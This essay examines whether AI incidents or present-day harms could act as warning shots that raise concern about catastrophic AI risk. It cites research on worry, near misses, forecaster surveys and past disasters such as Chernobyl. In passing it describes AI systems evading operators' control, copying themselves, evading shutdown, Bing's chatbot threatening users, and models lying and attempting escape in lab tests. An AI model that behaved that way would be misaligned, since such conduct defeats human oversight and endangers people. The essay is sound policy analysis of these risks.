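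Baum gave two ways in which this could later increase concern about advanced AI. First, social norms last, so researchers who are used to caring about the effects of their work will still care when AI that is now distant becomes ordinary. Second, reflecting on fairness to people alive today may lead a researcher to think about future generations, which is how many futurists came to the field. He also expected that work on present-day AI policy would teach lawyers and officials about the technology before they had to deal with more dangerous versions of it.

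Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people working on present AI problems and people worried about the distant future could use each other's work. Research directions, policies and partnerships formed now could greatly affect what happens later, so the second group should care about them. The first group could benefit from the second's forecasts and contingency plans.

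In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that dividing AI concerns into near-term and long-term mixes up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, algorithms that exist today could entrench inequality for generations.

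Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels lead people to misread one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

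Stix and Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law, where people sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Suppose a government considers requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models. One supporter may want the testers to look for racial bias, and another may want them to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on which danger is worse.

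Unlike spillover, this kind of cooperation doesn't require anyone to change their mind about what to fear, but the two camps must want the same measure. Spillover could happen even if they detested each other. Most of these proposals support cooperation. Only Baum's point about ethical reflection describes something like spillover, and it concerns researchers who think about ethics over years, not people who have just read about a scandal. Baum offers it as a plausible mechanism and does not test it.

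Trippenbach and colleagues instead want to organise people around jobs and children, themes that did better than extinction in a message test they ran. They expect this to raise AI's political importance and create demand for measures that reduce its risks generally. Voters would not have to think about extinction. But this works only if the measures that address voters' concerns also reduce extreme risks. An age limit on chatbots, for example, might fully satisfy worried parents but would do nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

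### Salience without evidence

An incident can bring extreme risk to mind without being evidence that the risk is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes the difference clear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe. In odds, that is 1 to 19. After an event, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the risk is real ÷ chance of the event if it isn't).

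The table applies this to three observations. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Observation over a year | Chance if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI gives biased results | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| An AI system evades its operators' control | 30% | 10% | About 14% |
| No AI system evades its operators' control | 70% | 90% | About 4% |

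Biased results are about as likely whether or not the risk is real, because they come from skewed data and careless testing, which would exist even if AI could never threaten humanity. They should therefore hardly change a careful reasoner's estimate of the risk. An AI system that evades control is three times as likely if the risk is real, so seeing one raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or from 5% to about 14%.

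The bottom row follows from treating such an event as evidence. Anyone who would become more worried if it happened should become slightly less worried after a year in which it didn't. People who wait for a warning shot rarely mention this.

The top row would change slightly if the company turned out to have known about the bias and sold the program anyway. That would be some evidence that AI companies are careless, which is part of the case for extreme risk. The event would then be slightly more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't. If the ratio were 1.1 instead of 1, the belief would rise from 5% to about 5.5%.

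It can be reasonable for a risk to become more salient to someone even if they don't think it has become more likely. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe but never thinks about it has been neglecting a risk that deserves attention. A story about biased software might remind them of it, just as a neighbour's burst pipe might prompt a homeowner on a flood plain to check their flood insurance.

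People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so a reminder can feel like evidence. News stories about biased software might therefore make the public think catastrophe is more likely, even though they shouldn't. Campaigners might welcome the added concern, but it is fragile. It may fade as people forget the story, and a critic can correctly point out that biased software was never a sign of catastrophe.

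### The distraction hypothesis

Much of the argument between the two camps has been about an effect in the other direction. According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to extreme AI risks takes attention away from present harms.

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016, in a passage that Baum quotes, that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Part of her complaint was that warnings from famous people had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while developers were building sexism and racism into systems that already affected people at work, at home and in court.

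The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. His comparison is less convincing now that Amodei warns of runaway models within a year.

A third reason, about the media, comes from *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk. Only one speaker argued that public discussion of a speculative AI uprising hides the harm AI already does, while six said that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety.

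The replies depend on what kind of distraction people mean. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about individual opinion and found that headlines about catastrophic risk did not reduce participants' concern about present harms. Crawford's point about money is harder to answer with a survey, since a foundation that pays for a conference on superintelligence can't spend the same money on a study of biased sentencing. Baum replies that the total isn't fixed, because if more researchers come to care about AI's effects on society, both causes can recruit from a larger group.

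Fully refuting the distraction hypothesis would show that fear of catastrophe does not reduce concern about bias. It would not establish spillover, because concern about bias might still not increase fear of catastrophe.

### Can people only worry so much?

Present harms could also crowd out extreme risks if attention is limited. Psychologists have studied this possibility as the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. If this is right, a large data breach might make people think less about catastrophe.

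Most tests of the hypothesis concern climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews earlier studies in Britain and the United States that gave it some support, because concern about the climate seemed to fall during recessions.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, since it gave almost everyone a new worry at about the same time. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a long lockdown. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth measure, how serious they thought it was for themselves and their families, fell by an average of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate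 change and 33% chose COVID-19.

However, Evensen and colleagues also found that people discussed the climate less on Twitter. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. Results elsewhere vary. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one study that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway and another that found a rise in several European countries.

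In these studies people went on thinking that climate change was serious, but it came up less often. A new worry doesn't seem to drive out an old one, but it can make the old one less salient, because salience is closer to attention than to worry. The studies therefore support the fire-alarm hope less than they first seem to. After an AI scandal, as many people as before might tell a pollster that they feared catastrophe, but fewer might bring it up themselves.

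AI may be different because the pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, whereas a story about a biased algorithm and a story about runaway AI are both about AI. Reading about the biased algorithm could lead people to read about runaway AI, but the story could also use up the space an editor has set aside for AI that week.

### Can one worry add to another?

Ekinci and Van Lange contrast the finite pool of worry with the affect-generalization hypothesis, which holds that worry about one issue can spread and make people more worried in general. On this view, concerns about AI would add up, so someone who was uneasy about privacy and then heard about job losses would become more willing to believe in worse harms.

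Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in wartime Ukraine from autumn 2023. About half said the war had changed their lives completely. These respondents had 2.35 times the odds of being highly rather than hardly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with people who reported a relatively low impact from the war.

The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the worry. Some people may pick the top of any scale, and others may have been thinking of the environmental damage the war had done. The pattern also appeared only among those who gave the highest possible answer. People who reported a significant but not total effect on their lives were not clearly more worried about the climate than those the war had affected least. If AI incidents work the same way, only very severe ones would make people worry more about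 other risks, and most privacy breaches would be too small to do so.

Worries about AI may also go together because they have a common source. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and concluded that the public sees AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Someone with that outlook might agree with almost any worrying statement about AI, including one about extinction. A pollster would then find that all the fears rose together after an incident, even among respondents who had never thought about extinction before being asked.

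### Unfairness is not loss of control

Hearing about a biased algorithm may bring the wrong danger to mind. The availability heuristic predicts that people will then think biased algorithms are common, but not that they will think of machines escaping human control. The obvious remedies for unfairness, such as audits, compensation and laws against discrimination, all depend on humans still being in charge. Trippenbach and colleagues add that stories of AI bias can seem abstract and far from daily life, in which case they lack the main advantage near-term harms are supposed to have.

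One reply is that somebody can explain the connection between present harms and extreme risks. If a headline about the invented hiring program said that a computer had discriminated against women, readers would think of sexism. A longer account might explain that the company had asked for good employees, that the program had learned to copy the old managers instead, and that nobody had noticed for a year. Readers of that account could more easily imagine the same mistake in a system that ran a power grid. But the effect would then come mostly from the explanation, so it would depend on whether journalists and campaigners provided one.

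The other reply is to rely on incidents that look more like the feared catastrophe, such as an AI system evading its operators' control. Such incidents are also real evidence, as the 14% in the worked example shows. But relying on them weakens the original hope considerably, because they are much rarer than privacy breaches and biased algorithms, which are common.

### The risk of taking sides

Some people who worry about extreme risk fear that linking it to present harms would make it a partisan cause. In the United States, algorithmic bias is part of a wider argument about race and discrimination that divides the political parties. If voters first hear about AI catastrophe from people campaigning against biased algorithms, those who dislike the campaign may dismiss the risk of catastrophe too.

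Campaigners could respond by choosing harms that don't divide the parties. Trippenbach and colleagues describe children's safety as a concern that Americans on both sides share. The difference between the results for satellites and science funding in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments also suggests that people are easier to persuade on subjects where the parties haven't yet taken positions. But Crawford and many other researchers on present harms are most concerned about bias, and they would have little reason to join a campaign that leaves it out.

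An agreement of the kind Stix and Maas propose would avoid this problem, since each camp could support the same law for its own reasons. Voters would hear about the concern they already had, whether discrimination or catastrophe. That might well get the law passed, but it would do little for spillover, which requires the same people to hear about both.

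## Why an AI incident may fail as an alarm

Even an incident that everybody hears about may fail to alarm people, or may alarm them into doing something unhelpful. In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI listed eight conditions that an incident must meet to prompt effective action against extreme risk. They were arguing against waiting for warning shots, so they had a reason to make the conditions demanding. The list is still useful for finding which conditions a particular incident would not meet.

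| Condition | What it requires | Place in the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The incident could plausibly happen | Before the first step |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the catastrophe | Action |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Noticing |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to experience it as one moment | Noticing, and learning that others are concerned |
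| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people already thought plausible | Spread of concern to extreme risk |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Attribution |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Action |
| Response availability | Somebody has a workable policy ready and can argue for it | Action |

The list adds most to the last step. An alarmed government might respond by building more AI, so backlash is a separate condition on the list.

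The list is less useful for explaining how concern spreads. A backlash could restrain AI companies without anyone thinking about extinction, so spillover isn't strictly required. Suddenness is the only item on the list that helps people learn that others are worried too, and it may not be enough. *Warning shots*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that political groups now live in different realities, each shaped by its own algorithm. If half a country blamed a blackout on AI and the other half blamed a careless engineer, there would be no common knowledge of a danger from AI, even if the blackout was sudden.

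Surprise matters more for belief than for salience. An event that everyone predicted gives people no reason to change their estimate of the risk, but it can still move the risk up their list of concerns.

### A pandemic made with AI help

A pandemic created with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, or where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they showed that someone had engineered the new pathogen, it might carry no trace of the AI system that helped.

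The best evidence that the culprit used AI might be in an AI company's records. But the company might not have kept the conversations if its safeguards had failed to recognise them as dangerous, and even if it had kept them, it might prefer to stay quiet. The culprit could also have split the questions among several accounts, or avoided the large companies by downloading a model.

Even if investigators traced the pandemic to AI, doctors and drug companies would probably be using AI to fight the disease, so many people would see AI as part of the cure. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines AI companies arguing that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the culprit had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through it.

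A severe pandemic could also fail as an alarm because it would keep governments busy for a year or more without necessarily slowing AI development much. The chance to prevent something worse might pass in the meantime.

### A cyberattack on essential services

A cyberattack makes a stronger impression the more it disrupts daily life. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. The 2015 hack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but power came back within hours and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

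AI's role is easier to establish in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. An AI company may catch the attackers using its model, or investigators may find code that changed faster than a person could have typed it. But once most hackers use AI, the public may find its role in an attack unremarkable.

The bigger problem is that an incident may backfire by leading people to use more AI. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude in a hacking campaign, it argued that the abilities they had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. That may well be good advice on hacking, since defenders need good tools, but it responds to an alarm about AI by recommending more of it. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would direct most of their anger at that state and little at the software.

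If attacks kept cutting off water and electricity, however, people would eventually doubt the defence argument that AI could protect them from such attacks.

### When failure looks funny

An AI system that turned against its operators would be easier to connect with extreme risk than a virus or a blackout. But a weak system's attempt to do harm will probably fail and may look ridiculous. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. It could not carry out the threats, so people shared them as jokes and Microsoft adjusted the software.

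Critics of waiting for a warning shot argue that the position is circular. If a warning shot is an event that makes people take the danger seriously, then someone who says "I'll take the danger seriously when there's a warning shot" has promised only to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing.

A failed escape attempt is still evidence of what an AI system may be inclined to do, because the failure shows only that the system can't escape yet. Adults laugh when a toddler threatens them because toddlers reliably grow up to be people who don't attack others. There is no comparable reason to expect an AI system's successors to behave better as they become more capable.

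There may also be no stage at which a rogue AI does moderate damage. *If Anyone Builds It* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. This applies to AI acting on its own. People can do a great deal of damage with fairly weak AI, but then the public may blame the people rather than the AI.

### Near misses that reassure

When operators stop a dangerous system in time, the public may conclude that the safeguards work. Research on natural disasters suggests this reaction is common. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. An engineer who saw an AI system copying itself only because they happened to glance at the right screen would have had a near miss. Luck would have mattered much less if a reliable alarm had alerted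 the engineer.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers don't learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Later experiments found the same pattern in decisions about storms. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reported that people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than others, or none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public.

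What people remember about a near miss affects how they respond to the next threat. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants who faced a hurricane threat about an earlier near miss that had done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing about the past or had heard about a near miss with a clearly bad result. They felt more optimistic in general, but their appetite for risk was no greater.

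People can read the same near miss in two ways, according to the researchers' explanation on PreventionWeb, a website on reducing disaster risk. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may decide that the city is resilient or that it is vulnerable. Those who think of the near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to take precautions than those who think of it as one that didn't happen. An AI company that reports foiling an AI's escape has an obvious interest in presenting it as a sign of resilience.

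A foiled escape may justify some reassurance, because it is evidence about the safeguards as well as about the system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an AI system will try to escape. The observer also thinks it equally likely that the safeguards stop either 90% of attempts or only 50%, so an attempt would succeed 30% of the time on average. The yearly chance of an escape is then 0.3%.

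Now a system tries to escape and the safeguards stop it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the safeguards are the better kind rises from 50% to about 64%, and the chance that another attempt would succeed falls from 30% to about 24%. But the observer has also learned that such attempts happen. If the estimated chance of an attempt rises to 20% a year, the yearly chance of an escape rises to about 4.9%, sixteen times what it was. The observer can reasonably trust the safeguards more and still be much more worried about an escape.

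Organisations under pressure can overlook near misses for years. Foam that broke off during launch fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes earlier launches that lost foam but, by luck, seemed successful. The accident investigators blamed NASA's failure to see these as near misses on a safety climate that put cost and schedule ahead of safety. AI companies racing one another face similar pressures.

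The storm experiments are only indirect evidence about AI. Participants were deciding how to protect themselves from a familiar hazard, whereas a foiled AI escape would involve a danger that most people had never considered. News of it could alarm them just by showing that such things happen.

### Getting used to it

The first alarming event may be too weak to convince anyone, and later ones may be too familiar to make the news. If Anyone Builds It calls this the "Lemoine effect", presumably after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. An AI that tries a little harder to escape than the last one isn't news, and by the time one tries competently, people are used to hearing about escape attempts. In about 2010, people could still argue that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators. Models have since lied and tried to escape in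 laboratory tests, and this has drawn little reaction.

Armed robots may be another example. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults using only unmanned machines, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to them. A film audience would once have seen this as the start of a robot war, but the press covered it mostly as defence industry news. Each advance was a small step from the last, and many people welcomed machines that could take soldiers' places.

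However, repeated incidents can also build concern. If each one is independent evidence of danger, ten should worry a careful reasoner more than one. The gradual spread of alarm that Grace describes also doesn't require any single event to be a shock. Repetition mainly weakens the hope that one incident will be decisive.

### How far sceptics say they would move

Some sceptics have said in advance what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in 2023 for eight weeks of reading and debate. Eleven were worried experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%. The other eleven were sceptics, whose median estimate was 0.1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

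In the study, sceptics would move only from 0.1% to 1% if an outside testing organisation found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Writers on warning shots often cite this as the study's strongest evidence, which is misleading. Such a finding would do the most, on average, to narrow the gap between the two groups, but a pair of escalating disasters would move the sceptics slightly further.

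The table gives the sceptics' median answers for several events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about an hour on some questions and about ten minutes on others.

| Event | Time spent | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | An hour | 1% | 1.0% |
| The same finding, in slightly different words | Ten minutes | 1% | 0.25% |
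| Two AI disasters, the second larger than the first | An hour | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger than the first | Ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| One AI disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | Ten minutes | 3% | 0.25% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | Ten minutes | 20% | 0.12% |
| The typical superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | Ten minutes | 5% | 1.0% |

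These are guesses by eleven people about their own future opinions, and the answers for the first two events rose about fourfold when people thought for longer. The guesses may be a poor guide to how anyone would react to a real disaster. But they suggest that achievements make bad alarms for this audience, since even an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem would hardly change the sceptics' minds.

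The sceptics ended at only 1% mainly because they started at 0.1%. Their odds rose from 1:999 to 1:99, which means they treated the test result as about ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% and gave the evidence the same weight would end up at about 35%.

Probability theory also limits how often sceptics can expect to be persuaded. A person's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by how likely each is. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

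The answers also reflect how participants expected society to respond. One sceptic thought the alarming test result would lead people to work harder on safety. On the hour-long question about two disasters, the worried experts' median estimate was lower if the disasters happened (17%) than if they didn't (about 23%). They may have expected the disasters to make governments act. A low estimate after an incident can therefore reflect confidence that people will respond to it.

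The last row of the table resembles the smoke-filled room experiment. Few events would move the sceptics as much as learning that other superforecasters had become worried. Only one event, which would amount to solving the problem, would reassure the worried experts more than learning that researchers they respected had become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that peers who changed their minds had learned something new. That is close to Latané and Darley's interpretation of the smoke experiment, in which people took others' calm as evidence that there was no emergency.

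Sceptics may support action after only a small change in their estimates of the risk. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance called for the same policies. An incident could lead to regulation even if the two groups kept disagreeing about the odds.

### The argument that no disaster is needed

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe reject the idea that governments will act only after a disaster. They point out that concern has grown for more than fifteen years without one, and that it grew especially quickly in 2026. They think most people would care if they understood the problem, so open letters, public statements and minor incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face can be enough to prompt action. Job losses could also create the political will to restrain AI, even if no system ever escaped control.

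The 2023 study has some evidence for this. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe during the study. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk since the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, even though no disaster had occurred.

A newer argument is that politicians would treat AI like the threat of war if they came to believe it could kill them. Most disasters that led to regulation killed other people, so politicians could wait until public anger forced them to act, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

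The nuclear comparison only partly supports this argument. Governments took the bomb seriously before they had seen one explode, but they responded by building it. The United States and the Soviet Union then failed to agree on the details of disarmament and built thousands more. Leaders who believed in the power of advanced AI might race to build it too. The argument also assumes that politicians can come to believe in the danger without an incident, which is the point in dispute.

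Critics reply that most people don't reach such beliefs by working out the consequences for themselves. They say people's beliefs about AI are largely emotional, and that vivid events change emotional beliefs much more than abstract predictions do. These events need not be real, and some of these critics suggest detailed scenarios, films or even a video game. *The Day After* and the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues offer some support for this, although neither involved a danger as unfamiliar as an AI takeover.

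### Preparing before an incident

Both camps recommend much of the same work now, because people who haven't heard the argument for extreme risk may not recognise a warning. One critic of waiting for a warning imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills thousands of intensive-care patients. The first hospital blames a power cut, and the next blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story start a debate about end-of-life care.

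Preparation could address some weak points in the list of conditions. Requiring AI companies to keep records of suspicious conversations would help with attribution. Independent investigators with access to those records could say how close a near miss had come, so that the company's account wasn't the only one. Politicians could agree in advance that a certain event, such as an AI system copying itself outside a company's control, would trigger a particular response, much like the alarms Grace proposed. A law drafted in advance would be ready if a policy window opened.

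Engineers can't always learn from a warning what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI companies, which respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model. A response prepared in advance might therefore have to restrict what companies build until they understand it better.

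Preparation also has risks. If Anyone Builds It notes that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks as their chance to do it, though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. A prepared group can therefore use an event for a purpose that has little to do with it. Campaigners who were waiting for an AI incident might exaggerate an ambiguous one, and people who later learned the facts would be harder to convince the next time.

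Many people who worry about AI also object to hoping for a disaster. They want to prevent AI from killing people, so they would see a fatal incident as a failure whatever laws followed. The hope can also be insulting, because it implies that people are too stupid to understand the danger until some of them have died. And anyone who thinks a small disaster would be useful has less reason to prevent one. One suggestion is to hope instead for moments when people are paying attention, whatever the cause.

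## What disasters in other fields led to

A law drafted in advance is useful only if a government becomes willing to pass it. The political scientist John Kingdon explained when that happens with a model of three "streams" that mostly run separately: officials come to recognise a problem, experts work out solutions, and the political mood shifts, for instance when new leaders take office. Major change becomes possible in the short periods, called policy windows, when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable mood coincide. Even then, somebody has to push a proposal through before the window closes.

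Suppose, for illustration, that in any month there is a 10% chance that officials are paying attention to a problem, a 10% chance that a workable law is ready and a 10% chance that the political mood favours passing it. If the three are independent, the chance that they coincide in a given month is 0.1%. A disaster that guarantees attention raises that to 1% for that month, and if campaigners also have a draft law ready, it rises to 10%. Disasters often change the mood too, which would help further, but a shocking event can easily come to nothing if no workable law is ready and the mood is unfavourable.

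A "focusing event" is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones, which is what people hoping for an AI warning shot are counting on. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. But being on the agenda only means that policymakers are paying attention. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found both successes and failures in turning that attention into policy.

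Interest groups partly explain why disasters have had different effects. Birkland found that after an event, some groups try to draw wider attention to the issue and others try to contain it. An AI company that presented a model's foiled escape attempt as proof of good safeguards would be trying to contain the issue.

Visibility also affects how much a crisis influences policy. Kingdon found that crises had more influence on transport policy than on health policy, partly because a plane crash is a public event that harms many people at once. Biased decisions and most privacy breaches are more like illness, since they harm people separately and often out of public view.

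Events can also build on one another. The United States tightened aviation security unusually quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The losses of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already brought all the issues involved to officials' attention.

### Five events and what governments did next

The table compares five events that writers on AI policy often cite.

| Event | Harm | Already in place | What followed |
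|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown in the United States, with very little radiation released | A national regulator and an international nuclear agency | Domestic reforms, including a new industry safety institute within nine months, but no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica | A United Nations framework, a decade of research and substitutes for the chemicals | The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, in 1987 |
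| Chernobyl, 1986 | Explosion that spread radioactive fallout across Europe | The same nuclear agency, with Soviet and Western members | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Accident with the same top severity rating as Chernobyl | The same agency and the Chernobyl conventions | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Deaths and economic damage worldwide | The World Health Organization (WHO) and binding health regulations | A pandemic treaty in 2025, with no enforcement powers and without the United States |

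The amount of harm a disaster causes is a poor guide to how strongly people and governments respond. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet about 140,000 people left the area, and the United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Confused official statements added to the fear, as did *The China Syndrome*, a film released 12 days earlier about a nuclear accident and a cover-up. COVID-19 did far more damage, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a treaty, and it left important questions about sharing pathogens unsettled.

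Three Mile Island led to no treaty because other governments saw the accident as an American problem. France and the Netherlands sent observers and several countries reviewed their own emergency plans, but the accident had exposed faults in American training and regulation that the United States could fix by itself. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No general treaty required it to warn its neighbours, and fixing that required countries to act together.

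The two conventions filled that gap. One requires governments to give early notice of an accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets up a system for requesting and giving help. Neither limits how many reactors a country can build or sets safety standards for them. A similar response to an AI disaster might require governments to tell one another when a dangerous system escapes, while leaving companies free to build more such systems. That rule would be worth having, but most people who hope for a warning shot want much more.

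The conventions came quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. The agency also employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. Without it, negotiations would probably have taken longer, though not necessarily years. Governments agreed on the treaty banning landmines in 14 months through an improvised process, without such an agency.

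Three Mile Island also contributed to the response to Chernobyl seven years later. After the first accident, the American nuclear industry's safety institute developed a system in which plants inspected one another and shared performance figures. Plant operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. An incident that leads to no treaty can still lead to safety practices that others adopt after a later one.

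The ozone treaty took longer than the two years that separated it from the discovery of the ozone hole. Chemists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and industry lobbied against regulation for the next ten years. By the time scientists reported the hole, the United Nations had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes and dropped its opposition. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, then backed a strong treaty. This history fits Grace's account, in which concern about ozone grew gradually, but the discovery of the hole still seems to have sped up the last stage, even though it was a scientific measurement and not a sudden disaster.

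Earlier outbreaks were also warnings of a pandemic like COVID-19. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments agreed to stricter duties to report diseases. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, experts called for better preparation, but governments did not agree on a new binding treaty. When COVID-19 came, the governments of rich countries understood the problem, but their voters wanted to be vaccinated first. These governments therefore bought up vaccines, which undermined an international scheme to share them.

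Near misses can also prompt action, although research has found that they can reassure people. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Wider agreements followed in 1968 and 1972. The leaders who had nearly gone to war could sign the treaties themselves, whereas residents of a city that a hurricane narrowly misses can do little except buy insurance.

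### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of these cases, prepared for people who work on AI policy, proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

- **Institutions:** a trusted body with technical knowledge can bring governments together.
- **Attribution:** the cause is clear.
- **Cross-border harm:** several countries suffer directly.
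- **Political alignment:** the main governments have compatible interests.
- **Available solutions:** somebody has a workable response ready.

The list overlaps with the eight conditions that advocates of a halt to AI development proposed, but it concerns treaties rather than public alarm.

Chernobyl and the ozone hole fit all five. Three Mile Island did little harm across borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disagreed about where the virus came from and put their own populations first. Fukushima is harder to explain, because the cause was clear and the IAEA was ready. One reason may be that most of the harm was in Japan. Another may be that the Chernobyl conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in international law.

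The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers hand-picked well-documented cases that people in AI policy often discuss and then drew the conditions from those same cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them, so many other lists would have fitted equally well. A fair test would be to fix the list first and then apply it to disasters that weren't used to write it.

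Some of the conditions also explain less than others. All five events in the table had a relevant international body, so having one can't explain why only some of them led to strong treaties. The case for institutions rests on the argument that the conventions that followed Chernobyl would have taken longer without such a body. Political alignment is a nearly circular explanation. It's easy to say after a treaty that governments must have had compatible interests, but in 1981 few people would have expected the Reagan administration to champion the Montreal Protocol.

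Governments sometimes reach agreements without a disaster. They negotiated treaties on Antarctica and outer space before anything had gone badly wrong in either place. Competition was arguably less intense there than it is in AI, which may be why they were able to agree.

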